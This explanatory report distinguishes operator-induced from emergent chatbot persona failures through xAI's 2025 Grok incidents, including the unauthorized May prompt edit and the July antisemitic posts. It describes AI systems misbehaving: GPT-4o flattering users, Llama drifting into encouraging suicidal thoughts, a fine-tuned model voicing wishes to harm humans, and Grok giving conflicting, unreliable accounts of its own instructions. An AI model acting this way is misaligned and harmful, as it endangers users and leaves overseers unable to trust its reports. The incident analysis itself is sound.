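# Operator-induced and emergent persona failures in chatbot incident records

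## What is the difference between an operator-induced and an emergent persona failure?

A chatbot's persona is the consistent character, tone and stated values that its makers intend it to show users. A persona failure occurs when the chatbot departs from that persona across many replies, not just in one bad answer. The failure is operator-induced if the operator, the company that configures and runs the chatbot, caused it by writing a bad instruction or losing control of one. It is emergent if it comes from dispositions that the underlying model acquired in training, with no instruction asking for the behavior. Users see only the replies, so they usually cannot tell which kind of failure has occurred.

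Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had three public failures in less than ten weeks in 2025. In May, the Grok account that answers people on X brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In early July, the same account posted hate speech. Within days, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. To a casual observer, these incidents looked like a single problem, a bot with political views it was not supposed to have.

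xAI gave a different cause each time. For May it reported an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's instructions, in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. For the July posts it described a software update that had brought discarded instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. And it put Grok 4's searches down to the model's own reasoning about which company it belonged to, in an explanation that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. All three accounts come from xAI itself.

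Even specialists confuse the two kinds of failure. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of the hidden instructions that companies give to chatbots, attributes the July hate speech to "unauthorized changes", but xAI had given that explanation for the May incident.

### One reply, layer by layer

When someone on X tags @grok under an argument about electricity prices and asks who is right, the reply depends on several layers that different people control.

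The oldest layer is pretraining, in which the developer trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), its safety description of the model, lists public internet data, third-party data, data from users or contractors, and data generated internally. xAI removed duplicates and filtered the rest for quality and safety. The developer therefore chooses the documents, but outsiders wrote most of what is on the public internet. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining also teaches a model to simulate a very large number of characters, because continuing a novel or a forum argument requires some representation of the people in it.

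In post-training, the next stage, the developer adjusts the model so that it answers as one character, the helpful assistant. For Grok 4, xAI lists supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well with human raters, automatic checks or other models. The developer chooses the examples and rewards, but controls the resulting character traits only indirectly. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that the training made the model more likely to take on the kind of character who would sabotage a customer's program, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is.

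A milder case of the same problem occurred in a commercial product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter people. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the flattery.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested how firmly post-training holds the assistant character in place in three openly available models. They had each model play 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions, and recorded its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it produces text). Then they looked for the main direction along which the roles differed. In all three models, professional roles like reviewer and consultant lay at one end and fantastical ones like bard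 and ghost at the other, with the default assistant close to the professional end.

The researchers could then track a model's position on this line during a conversation. Coding help and how-to questions kept it near the default, while emotional disclosures and pressing the model to reflect on its own workings moved it away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it was encouraging suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within their normal range reduced the effect. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. The result makes emergent failure plausible in general, but it is not evidence about any particular episode at xAI because Grok was not among the three models tested.

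The researchers used written instructions to put the models into roles, and conversations later moved a model along the same line that those roles had defined. Instruction and drift can therefore push a model in the same internal direction, which may be part of why their results look alike from outside.

In a commercial product, such instructions go in the system prompt, which is standing text that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Neumann and colleagues describe an order of precedence in which the system prompt ranks above the user's message, and the user's message ranks above anything the model fetches from elsewhere. Operators can change the system prompt immediately by editing its text, without retraining the model. xAI deleted a line about politically incorrect claims from the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function on July 9, 2025, and added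 a reworded version on July 12.

Part of Grok's intended character was in its system prompt, so the prompt did more than occasionally disturb a settled character. In the model card, dated August 20, 2025, xAI describes explicit instructions in the system prompt as its primary safeguard against deception, political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reports that adding them sharply reduced deception and bias. How much of the character came from the prompt is hard to judge, because xAI published only one score for each measure (0.36 for political bias, where 0 means none and 1 means significant bias), not separate scores with and without the prompt.

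Ordinary software, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, combines the system prompt, the thread on X and the user's question into one text and passes it to the model. People don't usually think of this code as part of a chatbot's character, but a mistake in it can change which instructions the model receives even if nobody has edited a prompt.

The model also reads material while answering. In the electricity example, this means the posts above the question and perhaps some search results, all written by strangers. The operator decides whether the bot can read the thread and whether it can search, and the model may write the search terms itself. The user controls only the message that tags the bot, which can be innocent or a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules.

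Last, an operator can filter requests and replies. xAI describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, along with narrow filters against detailed help with such weapons. The filters it describes do not cover tone or political opinion, so they would not have stopped a bigoted or slanted answer about electricity prices from reaching the thread.

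### Who counts as the operator

The word "operator" has a wider meaning in the EU AI Act than in "operator-induced". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, lists providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors as operators. The legal analysis *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the term an "overarching category". An importer would therefore be an operator even if it had no part in writing the system prompt. The nearest match to the narrower sense is "deployer", the Act's name for a company that uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that develops a system and markets it under its own name is a "provider".

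For many chatbots, the operator and the model's developer are separate firms. A shop may run a customer-service bot on a model it rents from an AI laboratory, in which case an operator-induced failure traces back to the shop and an emergent one to the laboratory. With Grok, xAI both trained the model and configured the chatbot. xAI names X Corp. as the company deploying Grok 4 on X, but xAI acquired X in 2025, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Some sources from 2026 use the new name, which is a trading name of XAI LLC according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Both kinds of failure therefore trace back to the same company, and the distinction is between how it instructed the model and how it trained it.

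### Three ways a configuration goes wrong

Operator-induced failures differ among themselves in what the operator meant to do.

A configuration is deliberate when people with the authority to set it wanted it in force. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok new instructions to assume that some media information is biased, and users accused the chatbot of a renewed tilt to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. A deliberate instruction can still cause a persona failure because the intended persona includes the values the operator states in public, as well as the current configuration. xAI, for example, presents Grok as a "truth-seeking" AI. An instruction the operator intended can pull the chatbot away from those values or have a stronger effect than its writer expected.

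Tampering is an unauthorized change. xAI described the May edit this way, saying that somebody had bypassed its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Tampering can be hard to distinguish from deliberate configuration. In February 2025, Grok's prompt gained instructions that shielded Musk from claims about misinformation. xAI representative Babuschkin blamed a recent hire from OpenAI who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and the AI news site The Decoder (2025) added that reviewers had reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. The employee made the change intentionally, and the company later disowned it. Whether it counts as tampering or deliberate configuration depends on who had the authority to approve it, which only xAI knows.

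An accidental configuration is one that nobody wanted in force at the time. In July, for example, an xAI software update unintentionally revived obsolete instructions that someone had earlier written on purpose.

### What the definitions leave open

A persona failure can be both operator-induced and emergent, because "operator-induced" describes what triggered the failure and "emergent" describes where the behavior came from. For example, an instruction to be lively and engaging might trigger a bigoted reply that the operator didn't request. The bigotry would then have to come from the thread, the user or the training.

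Outsiders also find it hard to establish that no instruction asked for a behavior, because they can check only the prompts they can see. The Decoder (2025) worded this carefully, writing that Grok 4 was "not officially instructed" to follow Musk's views.

The way an operator repairs a failure also doesn't show whether it was operator-induced or emergent. xAI responded to Grok 4's searches by editing the system prompt and promised to fix the underlying model. OpenAI edited a system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, although it suspected that training was the cause. A prompt edit is the fastest tool an operator has, so operators will use it whatever the cause.

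It therefore helps to distinguish a failure's symptom from its origin. The symptom is what the chatbot visibly did, recorded without any claim about why. The origin is the cause of the failure, whether training, the system prompt, retrieved content, user input or a software fault. Witnesses can establish a symptom with screenshots, but establishing an origin takes logs, prompt histories and experiments on the model, nearly all of which the company controls.

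The distinction matters most to the people who compile incident records. Each record is a database entry that describes one AI incident, with coded fields such as cause, harm and date. Members of the public and subject experts submit reports to the widely used AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page sets out a scheme for coding causes, with one field for whether a human or an AI system was responsible and another for whether the outcome was intentional. A language model can also do the coding, and the MIT AI Risk Repository runs one over the database's raw reports for its incident timeline.

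Researchers have not all divided causes in the same way. Ezell and colleagues group training data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding together as "system factors", because all four stay the same from one conversation to the next, and distinguish them only as subcategories. They judge a category by whether it helps an investigator find the right corrective action. That test gives some reason to separate system prompts from training at the top level, since a company can withdraw a prompt in minutes but cannot retrain a model that fast.

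Whoever keeps an incident record has to decide whether to file deliberate, tampered and accidental configuration under the same heading as breakdowns that come from the model. Under a shared heading, Grok would have three persona failures for 2025. Under separate headings, and if xAI's account is accurate, it would have two configuration failures and one model failure.

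## What happened when someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization in May 2025?

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. That day the account replied to dozens of posts, many on unrelated subjects, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025). The term refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of a campaign of racial killing. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, call the claim unfounded and cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are motivated by theft. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had repeated the claim, and that same week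 the Trump administration admitted a first group of white South Africans as refugees.

One user asked Grok how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered twice since 2020, then added a paragraph about farm attacks. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reported that a baseball podcast asked for Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics and got a figure for his season, followed by a longer passage on court rulings, murder statistics and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" ("Boer" here means a white farmer). After hearing about the replies, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got much the same material, according to Newsday (2025).

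Madison365 noted that many of Grok's answers that afternoon were relevant. Grok also raised the subject far more often than it endorsed the claim. In the HBO reply, it professed skepticism about "both narratives", and in the baseball reply, it mentioned official data that attributed the murders to ordinary crime.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the fixation ended within hours and that many of the replies were deleted. Most were gone by Wednesday afternoon, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot suggests it was instructed to mention white genocide*. The surviving record is mostly screenshots that users took because the replies were strange, so outsiders can't work out what share of Grok's answers the edit affected or how soon after 3:15 a.m. the problem began.

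### What xAI disclosed

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and posted its explanation late on Thursday, May 15. According to the text in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which the company did not name. xAI wrote that the edit violated its internal policies and core values, and that whoever made it had got round the existing code review for prompt changes.

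xAI also made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, where anyone could comment on each change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did not publish the text of the edit or name the person who made it, and it did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* added that xAI had not explained how an unauthorized person got such access without anyone noticing at first. xAI also did not say at what time it reversed the edit, or why a response on one political topic had spread to conversations about baseball and dog shows.

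xAI's statement does not contain the phrase "rogue employee", although many accounts of the episode blame one. The statement mentions employees only in the promise to stop them from changing the prompt without review. The phrase appears in a Grok reply that VentureBeat quoted, and reporters had already used it about an earlier incident in February. Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, an article by computer scientists, attributes the phrase to xAI.

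Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* took the missing word as a hint that the editor might not have been an ordinary employee. The day before the edit, Musk had shared a post about rows of white crosses in South Africa, claiming that each stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether that was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo guessed that Musk then had the bot adjusted, but conceded that it had no proof and that workers might have made the change to please him. The timing suggests a motive, but many people at xAI could have shared it.

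### Grok's account of its own instructions

Before xAI made any statement, Grok was already telling people that its creators had instructed it. When Nolan and Smith asked about the HBO reply, Grok apologized at length and said its creators at xAI had directed it to accept white genocide as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. It said this had overridden its usual concern for relevance. CNBC reporters got similar answers from several X accounts on Wednesday. By Thursday morning, Grok was instead telling them that nobody had programmed it to promote any such idea, according to CNBC Africa.

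Both answers are weak evidence. A language model explains its own behavior the same way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits its context. If the edited prompt is still in that context, the model can copy or paraphrase the real instruction. But Grok also draws on posts and news reports, and its Wednesday answers to CNBC cited several of both. Those answers described the odd replies and, on that basis, suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data", which repeated the public's own guess.

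The timing makes Grok's accounts of the incident even less reliable. In its apology to Nolan and Smith, Grok described the problem as already fixed. If it was, the edited prompt was no longer in the model's input, and the model must have based its account on something else, perhaps other people's posts about the instruction. Thursday's denial has a similar weakness. With the old prompt back in place, the denial could be accurate about Thursday without being evidence of what happened on Wednesday.

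How a user phrases the question can also matter. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* relays a case from July 2025 in which the most expensive version of Grok failed to show its prompt when a user asked for it, but answered yes when asked whether the prompt explicitly forbade revealing it. Willison later added that the failure might only be a display bug. He also thought that text another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search, but that there was no way to tell.

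The one purported copy of the May edit is weak evidence of what the instruction said. Grok supplied it to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, and Platformer reported this but warned that chatbots make things up. xAI's statement confirmed that someone had inserted an instruction, but not the wording in this copy. Grok's hedged replies don't fit that wording very well either, since a bot that had simply obeyed an order to treat the genocide as real would not have kept citing the evidence against it. Perhaps the order clashed with the rest of the prompt, or the actual order was different.

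### Why the replies still pointed to an inserted instruction

Grok's replies are much better evidence than its comments on them. Golbeck reasoned that chatbot output normally varies, but these answers made nearly identical points whatever the user had asked. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended.

"Hard-coded" may be slightly too strong. Grok made the same points in different words each time, at least once in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks, so the model was composing the passages and ordinary software was not pasting in a fixed paragraph. That fits an instruction in the model's input.

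Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, reached the same conclusion from how the bot answered irrelevant questions. He told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. He thought xAI was simply putting a block of text about South Africa in front of whatever users sent.

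Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also favored the system prompt as the explanation, but he gave 404 Media two alternatives. Fine-tuning might have gone wrong and left the model applying a newly learned pattern everywhere, or xAI might have amplified the concept inside the model. Anthropic had done this in 2024 with a demonstration version of its chatbot Claude, which brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to unrelated questions. That demonstration weakens part of Guzdial's argument because it shows that an intervention inside the model can also produce off-topic replies. Guzdial's point about speed is stronger. The behavior stopped within hours, which is easy to achieve by restoring a text file and harder under either of Riedl's alternatives, though an operator could also switch back to an older copy of the model.

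An article by computer scientists in Talking Points Memo describes a more direct test. Independent researchers began their prompts with a sentence instructing a model to treat the genocide claims as true and cite "Kill the Boer", and they got replies similar to Grok's. Such an instruction is enough to produce the symptom. Together with the timing and xAI's own statement, the test makes the system prompt by far the most likely source, though it doesn't prove that xAI's prompt contained such a sentence.

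### The February precedent

X users spotted the instruction that had shielded Musk in February. It was in Grok's prompt and told the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee thought the change would help and pushed it without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that Musk had not been involved and that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out.

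In February, outsiders could read the offending line and see how it would produce the behavior, and Babuschkin cited this as proof that the system worked. In May, they had only Grok's behavior and a company statement. The explanations also differ slightly. The February employee had skipped a confirmation, and reviewers had reportedly missed the change, while in May someone had circumvented the review. If both accounts are accurate, xAI's checks on prompt edits failed in two different ways within three months.

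Removing the February line also didn't bring back the old answers. In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. The chatbot had earlier named Musk and Trump, but both versions now called the question inconclusive, even after rephrasing. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected a deliberate adjustment by other means, such as fine-tuning. Routine model updates or different search results might also explain the change, and xAI has not settled the matter. When someone called for openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

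### The Holocaust remarks

On May 15, the day after the edit, Grok was asked how many Jews the Nazis murdered. Its answer cast doubt on the established figure of six million, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". By May 19, xAI had not clarified whether the answer was connected to the edit, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

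The Decoder thought the remark might be a side effect of the edit, which reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general. However, that account of the edit rests on the text Grok gave Tufekci. Instructions that xAI had approved could also have caused the remark. Newsday found "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" among the lines on GitHub that Thursday. Such an instruction could push a model toward doubting a historical consensus even without the edit. It is unknown which prompt was in force when Grok wrote the remark, because xAI never said when the edit was reversed.

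The Independent quoted a reply in which Grok attributed the remark to a "programming error" of May 14 and a rogue employee. Futurism found another in which Grok defended the remark as "nuanced, not skeptical". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, then reported that xAI had attributed the remark to the unauthorized change. That conflicts with The Decoder's account, most likely because somebody mistook Grok's reply for an xAI statement. Crediting Grok's unreliable explanation to the company makes the problem worse, because it makes the explanation look like a finding about the cause.

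### What the published prompts can reveal

xAI did put its prompts on GitHub, in a repository that xAI describes as covering both its chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. Researcher Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, wondered whether this would prove a real improvement or "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose manual adjustments they make after training and to keep audit trails of outputs, neither of which xAI had promised.

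The first serious test of publishing Grok's prompts came in July, when xAI blamed another set of posts on an instruction that Willison could not find in the published history. He noted that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged it to publish each prompt automatically when it went live. With manual publication, the public sees only the prompts that someone at xAI remembers or chooses to upload. A person who evades code review to edit the live prompt has no reason to upload the edit, so manual publication would probably not have exposed the May edit.

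### Cause or responsibility?

A question about baseball led to a paragraph about South Africa because of what the added instruction said and because it was present in conversations where it didn't belong. The lack of authorization doesn't explain the replies. If a manager had approved the same text at 3:15 that morning, the model would have received the same words and presumably produced the same replies.

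Authorization matters because a reviewer might have stopped the edit, but reviewers can easily miss what a one-line change will do across thousands of conversations. Riedl told 404 Media that if a prompt change was to blame, xAI had released it without enough testing. Testing the prompt on a few dozen ordinary questions would probably have caught the problem, whoever wrote the instruction. xAI's promised remedies cover review, publication and monitoring after release, but not testing a prompt before it goes live.

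Calling the change "unauthorized" also moves the blame from xAI to an unnamed individual, and outsiders can't check whether that person acted alone.

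## Which instructions did xAI blame for Grok's posts of July 2025?

xAI blamed three lines in a block of eleven old instructions that a software update had attached to Grok's prompt by mistake. One line told the bot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, one told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and one told it to sound human and be engaging. xAI disclosed more this time than in May, because it published the text of the instructions. But Musk and much of the press had already offered other causes, and not all of them fit xAI's.

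### From Musk's announcement to the shutdown

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had been complaining about the bot for weeks. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that in June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it described recent right-wing political violence as more common than left-wing violence. He also asked X users for politically incorrect facts to use in training. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

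The first antisemitic reply to get wide attention came the next day. Grok told a user that anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity in Hollywood spoil films for people who notice them. When another user asked which group was behind this, Grok pointed to "Jewish executives", as Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) reported. eWeek reported that in June Grok had called claims of Jewish control of the media antisemitic. That same Saturday, however, Grok also blamed budget cuts by Trump and Musk for deaths in the Texas floods, so it had not simply taken Musk's side.

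On Sunday at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added lines to the prompts it publishes on GitHub. In one, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. In another, it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them well. Most early coverage blamed the second line for the posts that followed.

The update that xAI later blamed went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, and Grok's posts on Tuesday were far worse than Saturday's. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in the floods at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, it named Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths, and added "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When a user asked what that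 meant, Grok answered that people with such surnames kept turning up in far-left activism. Another user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler and, when someone asked why, described rounding people up and putting them in camps.

Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a version of Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Maginative (2025) reports that it insulted Polish politicians and Turkey's President Erdoğan. Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

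xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update. For a while it answered only with images. According to The Verge's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, the line about politically incorrect claims was still in the published prompt at that point. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* gives the opposite order, with the text replies ending after xAI removed the line. The Verge was describing what it could see as it wrote, so its order is probably right. If so, deleting the public line isn't what stopped the posts.

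### What xAI said had gone wrong

xAI posted its explanation late on Friday, July 11, and it is usually dated July 12. It appeared on the @grok account, the same account that had published the hate speech. Maginative judged that people at the company had written it, and news outlets treated it as an official statement. The fullest copy is on an anonymous Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, whose wording matches the passages quoted by Engadget and in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

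xAI placed the cause in "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the bot produces its reply. The July 7 update changed that software, and the change had a side effect that nobody intended: it appended a set of "deprecated" instructions to what the bot received. Programmers call something deprecated when it is obsolete and nobody should use it any more, although it may still be sitting in the code. According to xAI, the revived instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts and left it "susceptible" to them, including extremist ones.

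Much of the block looks harmless. Grok was to mention any news related to a post, avoid stating the obvious, flag its guesses, answer in the language of the post, and leave out links and citations. It was not to promise users anything, such as a change to their account. It was also to be "maximally based" (internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who disapproves), joke where appropriate, and be extremely skeptical of mainstream authority and media.

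xAI noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and started to investigate. It didn't give an hour, so it is unclear how long the bot kept posting after staff knew about the problem. In May the company had promised a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers. Its stated reason for finally disabling the bot was "increased abusive usage", a phrase that puts some of the blame on the people tagging it.

The statement also describes how xAI tests Grok. xAI first evaluates a new model, then tests it again once it is connected to the bot. This second stage includes testing the system prompt against the kinds of people who use X. Either xAI skipped the second stage for the July 7 update or the tests missed the problem. xAI didn't explain which, but it promised more checks before release and better monitoring.

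### How the three lines were supposed to work

xAI traced the behavior to these three instructions:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and have no fear of offending politically correct people.
- Grok should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and make its answer match them.
- Grok should sound "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already said.

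xAI then described the effects of the three lines, mostly together. It wrote that in some circumstances they led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, so that certain requests could draw out unethical or controversial opinions. This fits the third line best, since an engaging reply to a provocation often plays along with it, and a reply that sounds human on X may well be rude.

The second line had the clearest effect. Grok reads the posts above the one that tags it, and on X those are often hostile. xAI wrote that the bot prioritized fitting in with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. The lines also reinforced any leaning that users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

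Grok's own replies also become part of the thread. If its first reply is slightly bigoted, the next user can quote it and ask for more, and an instruction to reflect the tone of the conversation makes a second bigoted reply more likely. This happened in the Steinberg exchange, where each question picked up on something Grok had just written.

xAI gave no separate effect for the line about offending people. Presumably it removed a reason to hold back, so that a bot already matching a hostile tone had less to restrain it. There is a smaller oddity as well. When xAI discussed the mirroring line, it quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which isn't the wording in the block it had just published. This may only be a loose paraphrase in quotation marks, but in a report about the effect of exact wording it is careless.

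Mirroring explains the later Steinberg replies better than it explains the first. The original post mocked dead children, so a bot that mirrored its tone would have joined in, but Grok attacked the poster and added an antisemitic trope about her name. Someone else in the thread may have already used the trope, or Grok may have learned it in training, since it is common online and xAI trained Grok partly on X posts. Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which would not happen if Grok were only copying its surroundings.

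The mirroring explanation does fit another edit. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an instruction never to "parrot the crap from context", which xAI deleted from Grok's public prompt on July 15. Whoever wrote that instruction evidently thought Grok copied too much from surrounding posts.

### The missing ablation results

xAI wrote that it had found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one component at a time, here a line of the prompt, to see whether the behavior changes. It is a sensible method for this problem, and much better evidence than asking Grok what had happened. At around 6 p.m. Eastern on July 8, Grok was attributing the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts what xAI later found.

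However, xAI published no figures and didn't identify the threads it used for the ablation. Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a useful ablation would run the same threads many times and report how often the replies were hateful with the full block of instructions, with each line removed in turn, and with no block at all.

The statement also doesn't specify what "operative lines" means. If removing a line stopped the hate speech, that would show the line was necessary but not that it was sufficient, because three lines in a prompt can easily have little effect separately and a large effect together. Showing that a line was sufficient would require adding it alone and seeing the hate speech start.

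A bigger gap is that xAI's statement doesn't mention the line about politically incorrect claims added to the public prompt on Sunday. xAI described the old instructions as *appended*, so the bot was presumably still receiving its normal prompt, including that line if the published version was live. If the hateful replies needed both the new permission to be politically incorrect and the old instruction to match the thread, deleting the old instruction would have stopped them, and xAI could truthfully call it operative. Deleting the new permission would also have stopped them, but nobody would know unless xAI tried that too.

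xAI did report one test of the whole block. After deleting it, the company simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. By then it had probably also deleted the public line, which Neumann and colleagues date to July 9 and other reports to Tuesday night. If xAI ran its simulations on the updated prompt, two things had changed and not one.

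### Was it the public prompt?

Before July 11, the published line seemed the obvious cause. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behavior "appeared to stem from" the weekend update that had added the line. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond, and that adjusting them to favor politically incorrect posts will produce a great many.

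The New York Times later tested the effect of xAI's published prompts by running Grok with prompts from various dates through the API, xAI's interface for programmers, and asking it 41 political questions from the research organization NORC. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok with the May prompt declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

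So a few public instructions could shift Grok's politics. But the test used survey questions, with no users goading the bot in a thread, so it doesn't show whether the same instructions could get Grok to praise Hitler.

The timing is some evidence that the public line did not cause the posts by itself. xAI published the line about 31 hours before the July 7 update, and the Hitler posts came after the update. If the line had been enough, similar posts should have appeared on Sunday night or Monday. This argument holds only if the line went live when it appeared on GitHub, which outsiders can't confirm, and if users were already posting provocations that could trigger it. Troll posts about the floods may not have reached Grok until Tuesday.

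The new instruction was also milder than its reputation. It permitted politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them well, and Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) point out in *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized* that the new instructions don't appear to ask explicitly for hate speech. The old line about offending people did not require substantiation, and the same block of instructions forbade links and citations.

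xAI soon restored the permission in a new form. Neumann and colleagues date its return to July 12, and the Times analysis has an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers coming back on July 15. This suggests that xAI didn't think the permission had caused the disaster. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musk wanted a politically incorrect chatbot anyway and might have accepted some risk to get one.

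Some reports confused the two lines, which are easy to mix up because one mentions the politically incorrect and the other the politically correct. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* described the outdated instructions as telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, which is the wording of the public line. Maginative blamed "new instructions", though xAI's explanation was that they were old. A reader of either article could wrongly conclude that xAI had admitted the public prompt was at fault.

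### Musk's explanations

In his first explanation, on Wednesday, July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That is compatible with xAI's account, since a bot instructed to match the tone of a thread will be easy to manipulate. But training also commonly makes models eager to please, and Musk didn't mention any instructions. By his explanation, the cause could have been the prompt, the model or mischievous users.

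xAI's first statement, on Tuesday, had pointed more directly to training. USA Today's *'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes the company as promising to "update the model where training could be improved". The phrase reads like boilerplate, and xAI may have written it before it knew much.

Musk's post of July 12 is harder to reconcile with xAI's public statement, made within about a day of it, that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" bot and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, "but there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation ...". The foundation model is the trained language model underneath the bot, and Musk expected the next one, version 7, to be much better.

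Both statements can be true if xAI's is read narrowly. The company may have meant only that no change to the model triggered the July 8 posts, while Musk meant that the model already contained the material that appeared in them. In that case, the old instructions triggered the posts and training supplied the antisemitism, so the failure was operator-induced and also partly emergent. If xAI meant that the model had nothing to do with the posts, its claim contradicts its owner's. That claim is also implausible, since no line in the block mentions Jews or Hitler.

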